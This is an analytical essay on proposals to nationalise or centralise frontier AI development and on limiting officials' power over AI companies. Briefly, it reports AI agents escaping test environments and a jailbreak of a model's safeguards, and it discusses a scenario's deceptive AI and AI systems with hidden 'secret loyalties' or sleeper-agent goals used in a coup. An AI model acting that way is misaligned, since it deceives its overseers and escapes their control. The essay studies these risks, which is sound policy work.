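The best-known proposal is "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published in June 2024. He meant it mainly as a prediction. He expected the US government to become frightened of AI around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a model helped a novice make a bioweapon or after Chinese spies were found inside the leading AI companies. He expected a government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028.

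In his account, the companies would agree more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) to merge. He expected a joint venture between cloud companies, AI developers and the government, similar to Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's relationship with the Pentagon. He thought the military probably wouldn't employ the companies' researchers directly. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

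Such a project would combine all five controls. It would pool the chips, the intelligence services would help guard the model weights, and a government chain of command would decide when to train and use a model. The government would keep the military uses for itself. Companies could sell civilian products later, much as Boeing built bombers before the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner also wanted a close alliance of democracies and an offer to share the peaceful benefits with other countries if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

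He wrote much less about who would check the people in charge. He suggested that the Senate confirm key officials, and noted that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project. He called the project's organisation perhaps the most important open question and left it to others.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal the first of its 32 recommendations. It asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, with support from the Pentagon, MeriTalk reports. The commission favoured partnerships with private companies but offered no specific investment plan, and its main proposal did not specify who would own the computers or control the models.

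Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done better than his political ones. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 21, 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts it examined had come true or were on track. But the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he could still be right. U.S. officials became alarmed about AI in 2026, roughly when he expected, but they responded with an export order and a review of new models rather than a single project.

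### AI 2027 and "soft nationalization"

AI 2027, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes a more forceful merger. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the trailing companies' AGI projects and have most of their chips sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. Outside researchers join the company and help it switch to a design that keeps the model's reasoning readable. A committee of company leaders and officials oversees the work. In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and a deceptive AI eventually kills everyone.

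The merger only partly explains why the first ending goes better. OpenBrain could have invited outside researchers in and kept the model's reasoning readable without taking anyone else's chips. The extra computing power mostly helps it make up for the delay.

The scenario also depends on having one clear leader. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel also by the AI Futures Project, puts two rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, because several real companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In a race that close, officials would have to decide which company received everyone else's chips, and the losers would have models nearly as good as the winner's.

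Computing power may also matter less than the forecasters assumed. In the scenario, OpenBrain's public model at the end of 2025 took 10^27 operations to train. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that. Companies also need chips for experiments, so a merger would still help, but probably less than the scenario suggests.

The AI 2027 forecasters don't expect outright state ownership. One of them, Scott Alexander, predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI companies will end up "in the same bucket as uranium miners", private but under heavy state control.

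*Soft Nationalization* makes this kind of arrangement its main prediction. It calls comparisons with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", partly because private investors have put more than $1 trillion into frontier AI. It expects the US government to combine several policies and gradually tighten its control as its security concerns grow, with full ownership only as a last resort. Officials mostly want specific things, such as keeping the technology from China or controlling its use in hacking and weapons, which they can get without owning a company.

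Soft nationalization describes 2026 better than "The Project" does. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market by letter, and OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 because officials asked. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, which is a fair point about this process. Relying on letters and requests also makes soft nationalization hard to oppose, because Congress never has to vote on them as it would on a merger costing trillions.

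### A jointly owned project

The research organisation Forethought has proposed a project with more than one government in charge, modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build the network alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

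*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how Intelsat worked. COMSAT, a private American company set up under a 1962 law, managed the system and bought the technology from competing suppliers. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent however many members joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 per cent on top of the American share, so the United States had to persuade at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

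Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, and its network reached every continent in 1969. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

MacAskill turned this into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He left out Taiwan, although it makes most advanced chips, to improve the chance that China would join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than those companies could otherwise manage.

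The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that cooperate, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Only countries could vote. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but releasing weights or deploying a model would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

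If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, barely above the two-thirds needed for a major decision. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project excluded their non-voting shares from the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds alone. The requirement that five other founders agree is therefore the more dependable limit on American power.

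MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards, meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. These measures would work best before anyone uses the model. To run it, a data centre needs a usable copy of the weights, at least inside its chips, so the allies would then rely on hardware to keep the host country from reading or copying them.

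| Proposal | Who would own the compute | Who would hold the weights | Who would decide on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Project | Probably a joint venture of companies and the government | The project, with help from US intelligence | A government chain of command |
| AI 2027, slower ending | Mostly one company, after forced sales | That company | The company, under a joint committee with officials |
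| Soft nationalization | Private companies | The companies, under growing government security demands | The companies, as far as officials allow |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, for its member shareholders | Nine founding countries, each with an encrypted part | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders |

The United States might not agree to share control. MacAskill points out that US allies control essential parts of the chip supply chain and could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. He admits that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks countries would act differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all influence. He tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, though he worries that it could be bureaucratic and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

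Sharing control with more countries could also make the project easier to spy on. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multinational project would struggle to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. Intelsat is a weak precedent on this point because its members had free access to the network's inventions and technical information, whereas a superintelligence project would have to restrict access to its own.

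### Is one project harder to steal from?

Aschenbrenner thought security alone was enough to justify a government project. He argued that no private company could withstand China's intelligence services once stealing the model weights became their top priority. He said protecting the weights would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, as well as guards for the data centres, and that only the government could provide much of this.

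There is little public evidence that AI companies can currently stop a top-priority attack by one of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5, its security level for such attacks, out of reach. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, its standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. The security standard in the European code of practice is only roughly SL3.

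OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have escaped from test environments, which is indirect evidence of weak security. Nobody stole any weights, but the escapes show that companies can be wrong about what their own systems are connected to. Some companies may have better defences than they disclose, since describing them in detail would help attackers.

Merging the companies' AI projects would not by itself fix their security problems. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing components could give China hidden access to its most sensitive data centres. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, and Taiwan still manufactures and packages most AI chips. The published version of the paper is redacted, so readers can't check all of its evidence. But if it is right, using the companies' equipment would leave the government with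 many of their security weaknesses.

Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each face a 10 per cent chance of theft in a year, and that the four risks are independent. The chance that all four avoid theft is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 34 per cent. A merged project would be safer by this measure only if its own yearly risk were below that.

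The merged project could have worse security than any of the four companies and still reduce the overall chance of theft, but it would also attract more attacks. Suppose each company's 10 per cent annual chance of theft reflects one serious attempt a year, and government protection halves an attempt's chance of success to 5 per cent. Eight attempts a year on the merged project would then give a 34 per cent chance of theft, the same as for the four separate companies combined, and a ninth would make the merger riskier. It seems quite possible that a foreign government would double its total effort, from four attempts to eight, against a project that its rival had announced as the key to military supremacy.

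The four risks are not really independent either. If all four companies use the same flawed software, one attack could work on all of them, and the chance of at least one theft would be closer to 10 per cent than to 34. A merged project would then have much less room for error. A thief would also get more from the merged project, taking the best model and everyone's best methods instead of one company's work.

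Hadshar and Tom Davidson reach a similar conclusion without numbers in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect a single project to be harder to steal from but a more attractive target, and can't say which effect would be larger. It would probably do more to keep model weights from less capable attackers than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive. They also point out that the government could protect several companies, or require all of them to meet a high security standard. If it can, most of the security benefit is available without a merger.

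### Racing and safety

Aschenbrenner argued that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous stage of development. He imagined officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, while intelligence reports indicated that China had stolen the weights. A company with commercial rivals would find it hard to wait. He thought the government had a better chance of making such decisions well than a group of start-ups, though he was not confident that it would.

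A single project would have no American competitors, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would help as much as it seems to. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's models. For example, the researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards worked for Amazon, which develops its own models. A single project might leave no outside team with both the skill and the incentive to find such a flaw.

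Some supporters of a merger argue that it would make accidents less likely, because each separate project is another chance for someone to build a model that nobody can control. This is a good argument if the separate projects would make independent mistakes. But a merged project would have more computing power behind any mistake, and no other developer would have a similarly strong model to help contain the damage.

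A single project could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead, which would give the country more time to stop and test. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the weights. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Hadshar and Davidson think the race would probably intensify.

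China might respond less strongly to a single American project than some fear. Its leading developers are short of chips, and conflicting interests among provinces and ministries would make merging them harder. But an American project would give Beijing an unusually strong reason to overcome these obstacles.

Better design might solve some of the safety problems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for a model. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risk would not also be measuring it. The experts who doubted the Detroit reactor in 1956 could only advise the Atomic Energy Commission. A board with binding powers could have stopped the reactor if its members had been willing to delay a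 project that the president considered urgent.

Forethought also suggests two compromises. In the first, a central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. In the second, the companies could stay separate but would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. The second option would bring much of the benefit of a slower race, and it needs only a licensing law, which Congress could write more easily than a law merging the companies.

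Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, but they stress their uncertainty. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several. That seems right, and it weakens the argument that the United States should start a merger early because one is coming anyway. An early start would help only if a merger is inevitable.

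Some doubt that a single government-backed project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If a frontier model cost $100 billion to train and the market was worth $250 billion, two developers could split the sales and both make money. The government can also be deeply involved through contracts and regulation without running the only project.

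### Who wants nationalisation in 2026

The idea entered mainstream politics after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman answered questions on the social network X that weekend. According to Futurism, he said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. The journalist Casey Newton took Altman to be against nationalisation, at least for now, and thought OpenAI's Pentagon deal might relieve the pressure for it. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would provoke nationalisation if they both eliminated office jobs and refused to help the military. Elon Musk called this a "good point".

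Supporters on the left base their case on who should own AI. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective work, and that if taxpayers ever have to bail out the industry, they should own it afterwards. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) would go beyond the 50 per cent stake that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. In Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. This would avoid the cost of buying out successful companies, but the government would be taking over when it had the least reason to expect a profit.

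In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and asks why people who believe this keep building AI. He also criticizes a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. He describes that threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is less fair, because it only determines when an emergency power applies, and a company could still face other legal consequences for a smaller disaster.

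Opponents include free-market groups and some of Trump's allies. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that David Sacks warned against nationalisation while Trump was considering public stakes. Adam Thierer rejects both the "hard" form, in which the government owns companies outright, and the "soft" form of equity stakes and profit-sharing. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that if the government owned AI systems, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He would address the risks with broad taxes and general regulation.

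Thierer's argument is strong against a permanent monopoly on ordinary AI products, because without one many companies can try different things and customers can switch between them. It is less persuasive about stolen model weights or an uncontrollable model, because people outside the market would bear much of the harm. But general regulation could also address those risks, so they don't by themselves justify state ownership.

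Supporters of nationalisation disagree about what the state should get. A public fund with non-voting shares would give citizens some of the profits but would not address Ackerman's fear of the technology. A secure project like Aschenbrenner's would give officials control without necessarily paying citizens anything. Several senators have proposed that federal agencies study "potential nationalization", but the Trump administration has shown more interest in shares than in a merger.

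## How joined controls concentrate power and what can limit that

A government can gain much of the power of a single national AI project while the companies stay private, by having the same few officials decide who gets chips, which models are released and who may use them first. Officials who want to keep people safe can start this process, so their good intentions are not much protection.

### How the power builds up

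Joined controls concentrate power most directly by giving the government exclusive access to the strongest models. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do. A month's lead gives little advantage for most purposes today. Hacking is an exception, because an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software during those 30 days could quietly keep it for spying instead of reporting it. The lead would matter far more if AI sped up AI research. If progress were twelve times as fast, 30 days would bring roughly as much change as a year does now.

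Officials can also reward and punish companies through permissions. Congress has to fund a subsidy, but an official can grant a quick licence or a place on a list of trusted partners without a vote, because it costs the government almost nothing. The same official can hurt a company by delaying a permission rather than refusing it, for example by asking for another round of tests while a competitor launches.

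Secret criteria make this easier, because a company that has never seen the standard can't show that officials misapplied it. Officials could also add demands unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress worries that the administration could secretly dictate what a model may say as a condition of its release, and points to an earlier executive order against "woke AI". The Center offers no evidence that this has happened. But a published standard that covered only hacking or weapons would make such a demand much harder to justify.

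The government gains still more leverage when it can use several controls against one company. Anthropic estimated that the measures taken against it in the Pentagon dispute would cost it at least ten times as much in 2026 as its Pentagon agreement was worth. A company that cared only about money would have given in, regardless of who was right about the contract. Even if the later export order was unrelated to that dispute, the next company thinking of fighting one department will have to consider what all the others could do to it.

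### Patronage in the "chokepoint state"

Companies can also benefit from official control, which helps explain why they might accept it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay on the June order, borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They describe it as a crucial point in an economic or information network, such as a payment system, where a powerful state can decide who gets access. The essay argues that the second Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling chokepoints to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules".

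On this account, the leading AI companies have borrowed and spent heavily and want protection from cheaper competitors. A review run jointly with the White House lets them present themselves as the responsible, state-approved developers while newcomers struggle to get in. The order says that officials will design the framework with AI developers and names no other group. The essay also cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted that the order had no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early. Without published criteria, it makes sense for companies to build good relations with officials.

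Events since then support only part of this argument. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models, although Anthropic was as established as any developer. Incumbents evidently can't rely on the arrangement to protect them. It doesn't keep out their most troublesome competitors either, because the leaked framework leaves out open-weight models such as Kimi, which anyone can download without Washington's approval. Just Security also expected the courts to immediately block any permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Commerce found an arguable basis in export law and withdrew its own order before any court had ruled.

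The essay is more convincing about smaller American companies. A start-up would find it hard to build the high-security environment that the framework reportedly requires during a review, so the requirement could protect the largest developers even if nobody intends it to.

### From exclusive access to a coup

Patronage distorts a market and weakens critics, but leaves elections and courts in place. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use AI to remove them. It starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them with systems that obey one person.

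The paper calls this open obedience "singular loyalty", and it could develop gradually. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders, and during a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how the robots should respond to illegal orders. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so a coup would not require a fully automated army.

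A "secret loyalty" is harder to guard against. The head of an AI project could replace most of its researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then tell them to build a new generation that appears to serve its users but will side with him when he asks. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the army could eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, though in 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover.

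In one of the paper's scenarios, a head of state seizes power without robots. Citing national security, he puts all frontier development under a new agency and keeps personal access to AI that is better than any human at political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides. He has opponents prosecuted selectively, stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, uses it to claim emergency powers, and then dissolves the legislature. A combined regime would matter most in this scenario because it would let him take the first two steps, central control and exclusive access, legally.

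A single project would make all of this more likely, according to Forethought. If one project is far ahead, only its own staff and AI systems understand its methods well enough to check for a secret loyalty, and those AI systems may have that loyalty themselves. No rival's AI could monitor them. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect all the AI they use.

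The whole argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design. Two of its three risk factors also assume that governments or armies have deployed such systems widely. The paper calls the risk "alarmingly high" but does not estimate it, and plotters would have to succeed at many steps. Opponents with models a few months older could probably expose some of the propaganda and challenge some of the prosecutions. That defence depends on the opponents having strong models, and it would weaken if AI research sped up enough for a few months to create a very large gap in capability.

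### Why a weak state is dangerous too

Leaving the controls with a few companies would also concentrate power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their own unreleased models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system. Without outside oversight, they could start using it to gain power for themselves. Forethought describes a more extreme scenario, in which a company automates its research, replaces its staff and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive has the robots make tiny drones to attack officials.

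Power could also concentrate more slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that people may come to need AI for ordinary life, much as they now need a phone, while a handful of corporations, whose leaders voters cannot remove, control access to it.

A government that can't act quickly might also fail to stop a dangerous model. A company that stands to lose billions has reason to dispute the evidence, and an attacker could do serious harm while a court considered it. Dario Amodei accepted much of this argument days before the June order, in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein. He wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that an outside assessment finds unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

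This is a strong case for letting the state stop a model, but a much weaker one for letting officials keep using that model or choose which companies may have it. A government gains little power by taking a dangerous model away from everyone, including itself. If its agencies keep using the model, it has the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. A law could therefore apply any restriction to government users as well, with exceptions for testing and urgent defence.

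### Whom the public trusts

More Americans would give the final say in AI safety disputes to the government than to the companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, while the order on Fable 5 was in force. Asked for their "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies", 49 per cent said the government should generally have the final say, 16 per cent said the companies should, and 35 per cent were unsure. Four in five supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

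A week earlier, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had found that likely voters preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22. Support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight wordings, so the majority is solid, but its exact size depends on the wording. In the same survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", though the question didn't specify who would control it.

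The gap narrows when people can choose both the tech industry and the federal government. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of registered voters thought the tech industry should have "a great deal of responsibility" for regulating AI, and 51 per cent thought the federal government should. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that people wanted companies and government to manage AI together.

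Support for government power also depends on what officials want to do with it. Many people seem to want the government to be able to stop dangerous models without being able to commandeer useful ones. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found that 53 per cent of adults thought companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent thought companies should have to give the military full access. Forty-five per cent opposed using emergency laws to force companies to comply, and 35 per cent supported it.

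The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67 per cent of respondents had "not too much or no confidence" in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had as little confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In 2024, under Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government. Under Trump, 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats did. People evidently judge the power partly by who holds it, which is a good reason to write rules that both parties could accept after losing an election.

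Surveys find more public trust in independent experts than in officials or executives. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 43 per cent trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 15 per cent for AI companies. Anthropic had an interest in the subject, but the result does not favour AI companies. Morning Consult also found an independent scientific or ethics board in first place, though with only 22 per cent.

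These opinions may not be very firm. In the Verasight poll, 56 per cent of respondents did not know enough about the Fable 5 dispute to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. A politician could therefore ignore the majorities who favour oversight without much risk, at least for now.

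### Eight limits and how they fail

Forethought, the Center for American Progress and the bills in Congress propose many limits on the power of officials and companies. Eight of these limits are especially relevant to a combined regime.

| Limit | What it blocks | Cost in speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Secret standards and favours to one company | Foreign rivals learn what worries officials |
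| Orders that expire | Punishment that outlasts the danger | Officials may have to justify a renewal during an investigation |
| Court review | Pretexts, and controls used to win a separate dispute | Officials' time; judges and some lawyers see secret evidence |
| Reports to Congress | Hidden deals and favouritism | More people who could leak |
| Testing kept apart from licensing and promotion | Officials judging models they want to succeed or fail | Some hours or days to pass on findings |
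| Access for more than one branch | A president's exclusive use of the best models | More users to vet and monitor |
| Several competing developers | One project that nobody else can check | More sites to protect, and pressure to hurry |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Abuses that depend on silence | Some legitimate secrets may get out |

Published criteria fail when they are vague. The regulation Lutnick cited in June was public, but Anthropic had no way to measure its model against "unacceptable risk". A better rule would specify a result, such as giving a moderately skilled hacker much more help than any already available model does. Officials could publish that rule and still keep the test questions secret.

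A time limit on an order does little to restrain officials if it is too long, as the Frontier Act's initial 45 days is, or if they can renew the order without new evidence. Short orders may end before a court can review them, so Congress could let companies claim compensation for unlawful orders, which would allow a case to continue after the order ends. Judges may still defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit majority did over the Pentagon's designation.

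Reports to Congress are an effective check only if somebody there wants to read them critically. Forethought recommends informing legislators from all major parties, which would help when the president's party runs the committees. The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override an order. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, however, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto, so an override would usually take a two-thirds vote in both houses. A stronger check would be for every order to lapse after a month unless Congress voted to extend it.

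The Atomic Energy Commission's experience is the main argument for keeping testing separate from promotion. The Commerce Department now tests models through CAISI, licenses exports through BIS and defends chip sales as good for American industry. Protecting CAISI from political pressure would require both moving it out of the department and giving it a director with a fixed term, its own budget and the right to publish.

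Forethought would set access according to what the AI can do. Legislators, auditors and all political parties could use AI that is good at strategy. Hacking tools would go first to people defending critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee military research without sharing it widely. Users could work through a monitored connection without needing a copy of the weights. Congress is the likely weak point, because it would need technical staff and computing power to make much use of its access.

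Competition between developers fails as a check if all of them need the same official's approval. It could also fail less visibly if an army bought robots from three manufacturers that had all used one company's AI to design them, because a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to all three manufacturers' robots. Forethought therefore also wants the manufacturers to rely on different AI projects.

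Whistleblower protection has about 70 per cent support in both parties in the AI Policy Institute survey. But it works only if some people know what is going on, and fewer will as AI replaces researchers. Forethought suggests having AI systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. That might catch a careless plotter, but a system with a secret loyalty would not send the alert.

A determined leader could remove many of these limits. Forethought's paper acknowledges this but argues that some would survive, such as a supplier's terms of service, which a government can't change on its own. In the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth could not rewrite the company's terms, but he could punish it and sign a looser agreement with OpenAI within hours. So a limit in one company's contract is weak unless its competitors insist on it too or Congress puts it into law. The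 paper's better argument is that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so even removable limits could prevent some attempts.

### One emergency order, with and without the limits

Suppose Congress had written these limits into law before June 2026, and Amazon's researchers had then found the same way around Fable 5's safeguards. Suppose also that a first order could last seven days and that CAISI had become independent of the Commerce Department.

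| Time | What happened in 2026 | What would happen under the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials phone and give it 90 minutes | Officials record the call and send Anthropic the evidence |
| 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter restricts both models with no end date | He can still act at once, but must name the published criterion, give reasons for each model and set an end date |
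| 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone | Fable 5 is offline, or runs without the risky functions if Anthropic can block them |
| Weekend | Anthropic's engineers go to Washington to negotiate | CAISI tries the jailbreak on Fable 5 and on rival models; committee leaders from both parties get the order and evidence |
| Days 4 to 6 | Talks continue | A judge hears both sides, partly in private, and can suspend the order |
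| Day 7 | The order stays in force | It lapses unless CAISI's results meet the criterion and Lutnick renews it |
| Day 14 | Lutnick lets organisations on his list have Mythos 5 | Any organisation that meets published security conditions can have it |
| Day 18 | Lutnick withdraws the order after Anthropic makes commitments | If an order is still in force, the judge reviews it again; any commitments are public |
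| Weeks later | Legion has dropped its lawsuit | Claims for compensation continue, and CAISI publishes what it found |

If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, CAISI could probably have confirmed it within days. Fable 5 would then have returned within a week, at least 11 days sooner than it did. Mythos 5 might never have gone offline, because Lutnick would have had to give a separate reason for restricting it.

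If officials were right about the danger, Fable 5 would have gone offline the same evening. The first order would have taken perhaps an hour longer to write, since the tests and the hearing would come afterwards. The greater loss would have been secrecy, because officials would have had to show a judge the basis on which they reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak. CAISI might also have needed more than a week to reach a clear result. The law could let the judge approve one more week, but officials might then come to treat two weeks as normal.

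The limits would be least effective against informal requests, like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. If only formal orders triggered the protections, officials would have a good reason to ask informally instead. The law would therefore have to make them record any request to delay or restrict a model and report it to Congress within days. Companies might still comply quietly to stay on good terms, but congressional committees would at least know what officials had asked of which companies.
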